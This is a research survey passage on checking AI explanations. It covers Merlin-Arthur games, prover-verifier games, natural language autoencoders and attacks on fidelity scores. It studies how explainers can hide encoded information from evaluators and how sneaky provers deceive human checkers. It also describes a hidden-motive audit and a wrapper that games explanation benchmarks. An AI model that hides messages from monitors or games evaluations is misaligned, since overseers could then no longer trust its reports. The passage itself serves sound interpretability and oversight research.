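$$\text{Prec}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[P_x\big(c(x)=c(x') \;\big|\; M(x') \subseteq x\big)\Big].$$

The condition $M(x') \subseteq x$ concerns only the values shown, and not whether Merlin would make the same selection on $x$. A pixel that is useful only as a code therefore has low precision, however well Arthur can read it. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

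$$\text{Prec}(M) \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon_c) - \frac{r}{(1-\epsilon_c) + r/B}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

$B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. $\alpha$ measures Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, and $\kappa$ measures a kind of correlation among features, where a feature is any set of values that an explainer could show. The theorem also assumes that there are two classes and that every input has exactly one correct class. Medical diagnoses often violate the second condition, but it always holds when the label is the output of a deterministic task model. None of the three players has to be optimal.

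With classes of equal size, the bound gives the following minimum precision:

| Completeness and soundness error (each) | $\kappa/\alpha = 1$ | $\kappa/\alpha = 10$ | $\kappa/\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Values that say nothing about the class have a precision of 0.5, so a bound of 0.5 or less guarantees nothing.

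Precision also limits encoding. Once a reader knows the values shown, the selection can't reveal more about the class than those values leave uncertain. On average, this uncertainty is at most $H_b(\text{Prec})$, where $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The encoding measure $\phi$ from STRIPE-X therefore can't exceed 0.14 bits at a precision of 0.98 or 0.47 bits at 0.90, and only a precision of 1 rules out encoding.

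At lower precision, completeness and soundness may fail to distinguish an encoder from an honest explainer. Suppose Merlin may show only one of the noise-free coins. If it always shows $a$ and Arthur repeats the value, both error rates are 25 percent. They are also 25 percent if Merlin, whenever it can, shows $a=1$ for heads and $b=0$ for tails, and Arthur answers "heads" to $a=1$, "tails" to $b=0$ and "don't know" to anything else. But this second Merlin is an encoder, because it shows $a=1$ only when the class is heads, although $a=1$ by itself makes heads only 75 percent likely.

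### Correlation among features

The constant $\kappa$, which Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation, accounts for data sets in which a code works on nearly every input but Morgana can exploit it on only a few. Their example has 14 images. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six images each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish.

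Each fish and each fruit occurs once in each class, so showing any one of them has a precision of 0.5. Yet Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones where Morgana can mislead Arthur. Both error rates are therefore one in seven, even though every explanation is uninformative.

To define $\kappa$, take a set of features $F$, here all the fish, and consider only inputs that contain at least one of them. For a feature $z$ in $F$ and a class $l$, compute

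$$\kappa_l(z,F)=\frac{P(z\subseteq x \mid x \text{ is in the other class and contains a feature from } F)}{P(z\subseteq x \mid x \text{ is in class } l \text{ and contains a feature from } F)}.$$

Each fish appears in one of the six fish images in the first class and in the only fish image in the second, so the ratio is $1/(1/6)=6$. In general, $\kappa$ is calculated by finding the highest feature ratio in each input of class $l$, averaging these ratios over the inputs, and taking the largest average over all classes and all sets $F$. Here it is 6. The bound then guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, consistent with the true value of 0.5. With $\kappa=1$, the formula would have given a lower bound of 0.71, which exceeds the true precision.

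For most real data, nobody can calculate $\kappa$. It can't exceed the number of features in a single input, but this limit is rarely helpful. If Merlin shows a square patch of fixed size from a digit image, there are up to about 784 possible patches. With $\kappa=784$ and everything else ideal, the soundness error would have to be below about 0.13 percent for the bound to exceed 0.5. If Merlin may show any subset of pixels, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

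Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that where such a feature set exists, Merlin would have difficulty finding it. They cite *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) as evidence. That paper treats the search as an optimization problem in which the goal is to find the least precise selections that still meet given levels of completeness and soundness.

### The relative strength of the explainers

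The other constant compares success rates on inputs where Morgana has a chance. Let $F_l^*$ be the inputs, from either class, that contain at least one feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class $l$. Then

$$\alpha=\min_{l}\frac{P\big(A(\hat M(x))=l \mid c(x)=-l,\; x\in F_l^*\big)}{P\big(A(M(x))=l \mid c(x)=l,\; x\in F_l^*\big)}.$$

If Morgana finds a misleading feature half as often as Merlin finds a helpful one, $\alpha$ is 0.5, which weakens the bound as much as doubling $\kappa$. Morgana only has to find features that Merlin also uses, not every possible deception.

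Giving both explainers the same algorithm makes a high $\alpha$ plausible but doesn't ensure it, because the same feature can be easy to find in one class and hard in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an extreme case. Images in the first class have only $k$ nonzero pixels, whose values sum to a fixed number $s$. Each of these images has a counterpart in the second class that contains the same $k$ pixels among many other nonzero ones. For the first class, Merlin shows all the nonzero pixels, and Arthur checks that they sum to $s$. For the second, Merlin shows any $k+1$ nonzero pixels, and Arthur counts them.

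Arthur is always right, but the pixels shown for the first class are equally common in both classes, so they carry no information about the class. To mislead Arthur, Morgana would have to find $k$ pixels that sum to $s$ in a crowded image, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. A practical Morgana would almost always fail, and the measured soundness would look nearly perfect because $\alpha$ is close to zero.

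### Tests on census records and digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the game could expose a hidden reason. They used census records to imitate a hiring system that accepts only men, and Merlin could show Arthur one field of each record. They penalized Merlin for showing the field "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin switched to a code, showing education for men and working hours for women.

When Morgana was included in training with the same penalty, Merlin showed "sex" again. With a heavier penalty, Merlin hid the field, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 percent, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped. By contrast, ordinary classifiers trained to hide the field from six common attribution methods kept an accuracy of about 98 percent, and the methods no longer highlighted the field strongly.

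The experiment had left out marital status and relationship (such as "husband"), two fields strongly related to sex. With these restored, Merlin could hide "sex" and still reach 71 percent, mostly by showing the relationship field. The bound permits this because the relationship field predicts sex. The adversary removes only the correlations that the explainer creates, not those already in the data.

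On MNIST, they compared the bound with an estimate of the actual precision. They trained on pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and searched the data set for other images that shared the pixels Merlin showed. For instance, one selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all 4s. The bound, calculated assuming that $\kappa$ and $1/\alpha$ are small, never exceeded the estimate. It was close to the estimate for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes.

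When Arthur was hard to mislead during training, a Morgana built as a neural network diverged, and it needed time to recover if Arthur later became vulnerable. An optimizer that searched each image from scratch did not have this problem.

### From pixels to concepts

The pixel version scales poorly. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) trained it on larger image collections and compared it with a version that selects named concepts. In the concept version, a frozen model scores each image for every concept in a fixed vocabulary, and Merlin and Morgana then each choose 32 concepts to show.

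| Data | Ordinary network, accuracy | Pixels, completeness | Pixels, soundness | Concepts, completeness | Concepts, soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The pixel results show that soundness means little without completeness, since an Arthur that always abstains is perfectly sound. The concept version does well on both, but Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for the method and do not claim to have measured the guarantee. They state that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ cannot in general be estimated from data. Precision is also hard to check here, because concept scores are continuous and two images rarely have the same scores.

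They also trained on synthetic images in which an irrelevant attribute, such as a gray cube, went with one class. When every training image had this flaw, the classifier trained with an adversary was 5.2 points less accurate on clean images than on flawed ones, compared with 3.7 points for a similar classifier trained without an adversary. When 1 percent of the training images were clean, the gap was 2.3 points with the adversary and 4.3 without it. This fits the census result, since an adversary can't expose a false clue that is reliable throughout the training data.

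### Provers and verifiers for written answers

Researchers have applied the same idea to answers that a weaker model has to check. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the general form, in which a verifier learns which evidence to accept from a prover that may argue for a false answer. They studied when the game's equilibria are valid proof systems, in which the verifier never accepts a false answer or rejects a true one. Wäldchen and colleagues object that this assumes a perfect strategy exists and that training will reach it, while many classification problems have no such strategy when the evidence is short.

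Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied prover-verifier games to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They repeatedly trained small verifiers to judge whether a solution was correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept. Over training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure also became more accurate.

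But the same people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions. Training had made the verifier more robust while also producing a model better at deceiving people. The verifier's task also differs from judging an explanation of a model, because the verifier judges whether a solution is correct, and a solution can be correct and easy to check without describing how the model reached its answer.

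*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to be both correct and checkable. It keeps the solver fixed and trains a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in checkable form. At the equilibria of its game, the translator is both faithful to the solution and checkable. In its experiments, legibility improved without lower accuracy, but the improvement is a qualitative judgment and the paper leaves human studies to future work.

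The other approach replaces the trained verifier with a fixed one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every prover from guarantees about average error. It cites Self-Proving Models (Amit and colleagues, 2025), in which a hand-written verifier queries the model about each answer. The verifier's soundness holds against every prover, while the model's success at convincing it is an average. Such a verifier needs no adversary in training, but someone must be able to specify what counts as a proof.

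### What a test on held-out data can establish

Critics of adversarial training can point to the subset-sum example. Arthur learns to resist only the deceptions that Morgana finds, so Merlin incurs no penalty for using a code that Morgana can't exploit. More optimization could then favor the codes that are hardest to attack.

The main reply is that an auditor need not trust the training at all. Merlin and Arthur are fixed once training ends, so the auditor can measure both error rates on new data, using a separate and stronger Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues work out the sampling error. With $N$ test inputs per class, both true rates exceed the measured ones by at most

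$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. For 10,000 inputs per class and 95 percent confidence, this is about 1.5 percentage points. If both measured errors are 1 percent and $\kappa/\alpha=1$, the guaranteed precision falls from 0.98 to 0.95. If the test data differ from the cases that the system will meet in use, the auditor has to add a further allowance for the difference.

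This reply is strongest where the auditor can try every selection. With 14 fields and up to seven shown, there are 3,432 ways to choose exactly seven, few enough to search completely. A complete search makes Morgana as strong as possible, which settles $\alpha$ and leaves only $\kappa$ unknown. Data in hiring and criminal justice often have about this many fields.

A complete search is impossible for images and text, so a measured soundness error is only a lower bound. A better Morgana might mislead Arthur on more of the same inputs, and testing on more data doesn't solve this. Wäldchen and colleagues answer that Merlin and Arthur are limited too, since they have to learn their code from the training data and it has to work on new inputs. This makes an elaborate code like subset sum unlikely for small networks, but it is less reassuring when the explainer is much more capable than the auditor's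 adversary. Turan and colleagues reported 99.99 percent soundness for their concept classifiers on CIFAR-100 using a two-layer network as Morgana.

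## The case for limited optimization from a readable starting point

The methods described so far all change what the evaluator learns or accepts. Another approach restrains the explainer and leaves the evaluator able to learn a code. Developers start from an explainer that already writes readable text, penalize it for moving away from that text, and stop training well short of the highest possible score. Training may then end before the explainer learns to use a code, even if the highest-scoring explainer would use one.

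The main test of this approach is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It trains an explainer and an evaluator together to describe a language model's internal states in English. In the published runs, the explanations stayed readable, and tests found little sign that they contained a code. But many of their claims were false, and a later experiment that started from deliberate falsehoods reached almost the same score.

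### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. A natural language autoencoder explains one activation at a time, so its evaluator has to recover a list of numbers instead of a label.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build both networks from copies of the task model. The explainer, which they call the activation verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in the slot where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a text $z$. The evaluator, or activation reconstructor, is a copy that ends at the layer $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and outputs a reconstruction $g(z)$. Training minimizes the average squared error,

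$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert h - g(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and report the fidelity score as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

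Each training step updates both networks on the same batch. The evaluator's update is ordinary regression, which moves its output for each text closer to the activation that the text describes. The explainer affects the error only through the words it writes, so it needs reinforcement learning. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample several texts for each activation, reward each by its negative error, and make those with above-average rewards more likely.

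The explainer's reward treats the evaluator as fixed within a step, but by the next step the evaluator has learned from the explainer's latest texts. The two are therefore trained together, as in the L2X experiments, where the evaluator learned to predict digits from single pixels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

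### What keeps the text readable

An unprepared copy of the task model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off text snippets at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The explainer learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the evaluator learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude sees only the snippet, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation represents. The explainer keeps their style of short paragraphs through the rest of training.

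Reinforcement learning then adds a penalty for drifting from this starting point. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a comparison between the explainer's probabilities for each next token and the probabilities it had after the supervised stage. If $\pi$ is the current explainer, $\pi_0$ its starting version and $r$ the reward for reconstruction, training maximizes

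$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(h,z)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h)\big)\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole texts, in nats, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Any change in the explainer's writing has to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The explainer also has to keep its text under 500 tokens. The training activations come from contexts longer than that, so it can't repeat the whole input, although it does quote some sentences word for word. The limit does little to prevent codes, because 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 8,300 bits.

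Explainers may not need most of that space. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a mild length penalty shortened explanations by 28 percent without reducing the variance explained. A stronger penalty shortened them by about 40 percent and reduced the variance explained by 0.015. So much of an ordinary explanation contributes almost nothing to the score. Training had apparently not used these spare words to carry a code, though it still could.

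The form of the reward also affects readability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply a logarithm to the explainer's reward. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better and more coherent at the same level of variance explained. Two explainers with equal scores can therefore produce writing that differs considerably in readability.

### What changed during training

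After the supervised stage, an autoencoder typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. Outside Anthropic, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 53 to about 78 percent over 800 steps.

The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, the next 0.1 takes until step 10,000. This supports the case for limited optimization, because the last gains in score, where a code would be most useful, also take the most steps. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

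The explanations became more informative as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers, some about user traits implied by the context. Results improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test. The explanations also helped an automated auditor examine a Claude model trained to have a hidden motive, which they would not have done if they were in a code that only the evaluator could read. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the explanations and in under 3 percent without them.

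Rewording the explanations barely reduced the variance explained, and this reduction did not grow during training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model rewrite the text from one released autoencoder and likewise found no private code.

Without the supervised start, some runs in early experiments degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up. In the published runs, writing quality declined steadily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimization pressure, training would probably produce hidden codes, though they haven't seen this happen.

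Averages can also hide failures. *NLA Thought Anchors*, a set of experiments on how explanations relate to a model's answers, found garbled tokens, repetition and blocks of emoji only for activations behind wrong answers. Those are often the cases an auditor most wants to understand.

### False claims and what the score can see

Many explanations contain false statements about the text given to the task model. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one explanation named a source the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training.

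Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the evaluator relies on true claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the reconstruction again. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The score therefore favors true claims to some extent. But the differences were noisy, and they call the evaluator only a weak check on individual claims.

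Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness follows from the objective. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still misdescribe what the activation does. Denamganaï makes a similar argument and tests it using the autoencoder's own evaluator. True descriptions scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions with one false claim, they scored better only 60.2 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Even that small advantage is uncertain, because the test used 35 comparisons and had a standard error of 6.7 points.

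Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method, saw the same pattern. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, a text about Alice giving apples to Bob yielded a description of Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions were still specific enough to identify the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases, but they often left out facts the activation contained. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a linear classifier could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time, but the descriptions included that digit only 52 percent of the time.

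### Starting from false summaries

If training changes the explainer only a limited amount, the result should depend heavily on where it starts. Researchers outside Anthropic tested this by changing the summaries that Claude wrote for the supervised stage. They used Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model.

They first had every summary end with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The explainer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed it completely. They then had Claude add praise of Carthage throughout the summaries. The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9 percent within 100 steps and to 0.6 percent within 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that carried no information about the activation took up space that more useful words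 could fill.

In one experiment, Claude wrote false statements related to each text. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares this run with one that used ordinary summaries. For 1,000 new texts, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the explainer's claims were true.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
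|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's summaries, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained from the explainer's text, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two runs reached nearly the same score, even though one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. During training, the run with the false start became slightly more truthful, while the run with the ordinary start became much less truthful. The Claude models' rate of false claims, by contrast, stayed flat. The small model and data set used in these two runs may explain the difference.

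Mostly false text could support such a good reconstruction in two ways. First, a few true words may be enough. Even when Claude wrote falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the end of the snippet correctly, and an autoencoder that started only from the part of the summary about the last token reached 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may vary with the text in a regular way that the evaluator has learned to decode. If Portuguese fishing villages reliably stand for Latin American textiles, the explanation is in code, even if it reads fluently. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

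A quick follow-up started from an explainer trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It ended with a score of 0.67, the same as the ordinary run trained alongside it, and produced invented passages that often had the right subject or tone. Very different kinds of text can therefore earn about the same score. Limited optimization largely preserves the kind of text it starts from, so it helps keep readable text readable, but it offers no similar protection against false claims.

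### What a drift penalty can promise

The drift penalty does support a precise guarantee against codes. Let $C$ be a secret, for example which of ten classes an input belongs to, and suppose the starting model's text doesn't depend on it. Write $q$ for the starting model's distribution over texts, $p(\cdot \mid c)$ for the trained explainer's distribution when the secret is $c$, and $p$ for the average of these distributions over all values of $c$. Then

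$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\,q)\big] = I(C;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) \;\ge\; I(C;Z).$$

The left side is the expected drift, and $I(C;Z)$ is the information that the text $Z$ carries about the secret. The inequality holds because a divergence is never negative. So the information the explainer sends about the secret can't exceed its expected drift. If the starting text depends on something else, such as the topic, the same argument applies within each topic.

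Naming one of ten equally likely classes without error takes $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats of information, so it requires at least that much drift. With a drift of 1 nat, the code can be at most about 69 percent accurate, and with 0.1 nats, at most about 26 percent. Random guessing is 10 percent accurate.

A trained explainer can encode the class in text that looks entirely natural and still stay within the drift limit. Suppose the starting model opens its explanations with one of ten stock phrases, each equally often and regardless of the class. The trained explainer could assign one phrase to each class. Its drift would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and the starting model might have written any of its texts.

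In practice the penalty allows much more than this. If training improves the penalized objective overall, the drift times $\beta$ can't exceed the gain in reward, so the penalty caps drift indirectly. Suppose the reward is the negative squared error and the variance explained rises from 0.35 to 0.75. For activations of length 1, the gain is at most 0.4. With $\beta = 0.01$, the drift could be as high as 40 nats, or about 58 bits, per explanation. The actual runs use rescaled rewards, so their limits differ.

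The Carthage experiment gives an idea of how far real runs drift. If the starting explainer left out the sentence once in 100 explanations, an explainer that never includes it has drifted by at least $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. The penalty allowed this much drift within 100 steps, which is twice the drift needed to name one of ten classes.

The guarantee also requires the starting text to be independent of the secret. If the starting model already opens with the phrase for the right class half the time, the explainer can make the code perfect with a drift of only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats. Chalnev's version avoids this problem by measuring drift from the original language model, which sees neither the activation nor the instructions. That model's text can't depend on any secret in the activation, so the drift limits the total information the description conveys about the activation. But this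 penalizes true statements as much as a code that carries the same amount of information.

If an explainer is penalized for drifting from a model that already summarizes well, it can keep giving the accurate descriptions that model gives without being penalized, but adopting a new code increases the penalty. This is the strongest argument for a readable starting point, and it depends on the starting descriptions being accurate.

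### Stopping early and choosing a checkpoint

The best point to stop training depends on what an auditor wants to know. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B with a drift weight of 0.01 and a limit of 150 tokens. They tested whether the explanations revealed facts an auditor might want, such as when a book was written or the method behind an answer to a math problem. Results on every test improved sharply over the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, results on historical period and math declined while the reconstruction reward kept rising. Other results leveled off, except that the explanations kept getting better at revealing a secret word for most of training.

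Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the explainer directly for true claims, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but seemingly because the explanations grew vague and hedged. When they added it only for a final 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and vagueness increased much less.

Such results encourage developers to save several versions of the explainer during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on a held-out test. Choosing this way is a mild form of optimization against the test, because a choice among $k$ checkpoints has only $k$ possible outcomes and so can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits about the test data. For 20 checkpoints, that is about 4.3 bits in total, whereas the training runs of Bazzani and Mossing used over a million scored texts.

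Even choosing among checkpoints, a mild form of optimization, weakens the test. Suppose each checkpoint has a 1 percent chance of passing by luck even though it would fail on new cases. With 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 20 percent, and the developer would then probably choose it. Selecting among 12 training runs with ten checkpoints each can reveal up to 6.9 bits of information about the test, and each further round of changes and retesting adds more.

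The limit of $\log_2 k$ bits also covers only what the choice adds, not codes that the checkpoints already learned during training. If the held-out score measures reconstruction on new text, choosing the best checkpoint could favor the one with the most effective code. A test with known answers is a better basis for the choice, but the developer then needs separate cases, not used in any choice, to measure how good the chosen explainer is.

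## Whether a guarantee survives when the score is estimated by a model

A theorem shows that the best explanations under EVAL-X do not encode, but it assumes that the evaluator outputs exact probabilities. In practice, developers train a network to estimate those probabilities, so an explainer can raise its score either by showing better inputs or by showing inputs on which the network is wrong. The difference between the score as defined and a learned model's estimate of it is called misestimation. A guarantee survives if misestimation is small for every explainer that training could produce. This is hard to establish because optimization favors explainers for which misestimation is large. It is less clear how much damage misestimation does in practice, since the best-known attack on EVAL-X would mostly work even with exact probabilities.

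### A bound of twice the error

Write $S(e)$ for the exact score of an explainer $e$ and $\hat S(e)$ for the estimated one. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every explainer. Let $\hat e$ be the explainer with the highest estimated score and $e^*$ the one with the highest exact score. Then

$$S(\hat e) \;\ge\; \hat S(\hat e) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat S(e^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; S(e^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

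The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat e$ has the highest estimated score. Training on the estimate instead of the true score therefore lowers the true score by at most $2\varepsilon$.

The chosen explainer may still encode, but giving the evaluator its code would improve the prediction by at most $2\varepsilon$ nats. This is because an evaluator given the code can predict no better than one given the whole input, and the best possible EVAL-X score equals that level of prediction. With the three noisy coins, the encoder that hides the switching coin scores 0.116 nats below the best explanation, so training can't select it if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.058.

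This argument holds only if the explainer may show every relevant input, because even a perfect estimate can favor an encoder when the length limit is tight.

STRIPE-X multiplies the estimated amount of encoding by a weight and subtracts the result from the score, so it magnifies errors in that estimate. With the weight of 20 that Puli and colleagues used, an error of 0.02 nats in the estimate becomes 0.4 nats in the score, and the bound allows a loss of 0.8 nats. For a yes-or-no label with even odds, the difference between guessing and certainty is only 0.69 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing about how informative the explanations are. Small overestimates of encoding can also cause false alarms. A score below −0.69 counts as proof of encoding, and in the test with cats and dogs, the explainer that always shows the same patch scored −0.61. Overestimating its encoding by just over 0.004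 nats would have flagged it.

The limit on encoding itself holds up better. Suppose the estimated penalty is off by at most $\eta$ for every explainer, the EVAL-X part is exact, and the explainer could have chosen not to encode. The best-scoring explainer then has a true penalty of at most

$$\frac{I(y;x)}{\alpha} + 2\eta,$$

which is the earlier limit for an exact penalty plus $2\eta$, so the weight $\alpha$ does not multiply the error. For the coins, with $\alpha=20$ and $\eta=0.02$, the limit is about 0.058 nats, compared with 0.102 for the full encoder. A high weight combined with a poor estimate is therefore more likely to yield useless explanations than coded ones.

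### Why the error is hard to limit for every explainer

Developers train an EVAL-X evaluator to be accurate on average over random selections, but an explainer can pick the selection on which the evaluator errs most in the explainer's favor. During training on MNIST, each of the 784 pixels has an even chance of being hidden, so the evaluator receives 392 pixels on average and fewer than 300 less than once in a billion draws. People want explanations that show far fewer pixels, so the evaluator has to extrapolate to score them. A developer could draw short selections more often without changing what the ideal evaluator outputs, but there are 80 million ways to choose even three pixels.

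Puli and colleagues construct an extreme example of a faulty evaluator. The label is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads, and two further inputs are pure noise. The evaluator gives label 1 a probability of 100% whenever it receives only the first noise input, and gives label 0 a probability of 100% whenever it receives only the second. An explainer that picks the noise input to match the label gets a perfect score.

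Ordinary training would correct such a large error, but a smaller one can persist. Suppose the evaluator gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 when it sees only the first noise input and 0.4 when it sees only the second, where both should be 0.5. This raises its training loss, averaged over the 16 possible selections, by only 0.0026 nats. The explainer gains 0.18 nats on every input, about 70 times as much. For probabilities near one half, the evaluator's excess loss grows with the square of the error, while the explainer's gain grows in proportion to the error. Cutting the excess loss to a hundredth would therefore cut the explainer's gain only to a tenth.

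The problem grows with the number of explanations available. If $m$ explanations are equally good and their estimated scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest estimate exceeds the true score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ on average. This limit is about $3.7\sigma$ when the explainer selects one of 784 pixels and $5\sigma$ when it selects two. Errors on similar selections are correlated, so the actual excess would be smaller. Testing the explainer on new images would not remove the excess if the same evaluator does the scoring, because its systematic errors recur on those images. The Merlin-Arthur bound avoids this difficulty by using measured error rates, but it has other unknown constants.

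### Retinal images

Misestimation can show up even when nobody knows the exact probabilities. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, compared methods that rank all the parts of an input by importance. They kept a growing share of the top-ranked parts and recorded the average log-probability that an evaluator trained on random masks gave the true label. They prove that, with exact probabilities, an explainer without access to the true label can't score higher on average with part of the input than with all of it.

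When the evaluator graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, one such method scored slightly higher with part of the image than with all of it. Another did the same on hospital discharge summaries. This can't happen with exact probabilities, so the excess must come from estimation error. If the partial images outscore the full ones by $d$, at least one of the two estimates is off by $d/2$ or more, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $d/2$. Jethani and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may fit small selections more easily than large ones. They had checked that it matched the original classifier on full images, but that check doesn't guarantee accurate scores for partial ones.

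Methods that received the true label exceeded the full-image score by more than methods that did not, and Jethani and colleagues attribute most of this to label leakage. An explainer given the label can hide evidence against it. In their example, a patient has a 55 percent chance of readmission, but removing the word "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain makes the chance look like 80 percent.

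So misestimation was the smaller problem here. But the two methods that revealed it were not trained to maximize this score, because standard training requires smooth operations and picking the top-ranked inputs is not smooth. Schinagl and colleagues have since trained an explainer on deletion and insertion by replacing pixel sorting with a smooth approximation. Training directly on the score in this way could produce a larger excess than the one on the retinal images.

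### An attack through the task model

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, presents the two attacks that critics of fidelity scores cite most. One targets comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the other targets EVAL-X, and they support different conclusions.

As before, comprehensiveness compares the task model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the words left out of the explanation, and sufficiency compares its confidence on the full text with its confidence on the shown words alone. Hsia and colleagues reverse the usual sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both scores, and their sum can't exceed 1.

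Both scores depend on how the task model treats fragments of text that don't occur in normal use. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by building a wrapper around the task model. They trained a second network to recognize whether a text was a full review, the highlighted tenth of one, or what remained after removing the highlighted words. The wrapper passed full reviews to the original model. It assigned the predicted class full confidence when given only the highlighted words and zero confidence when given the remaining words.

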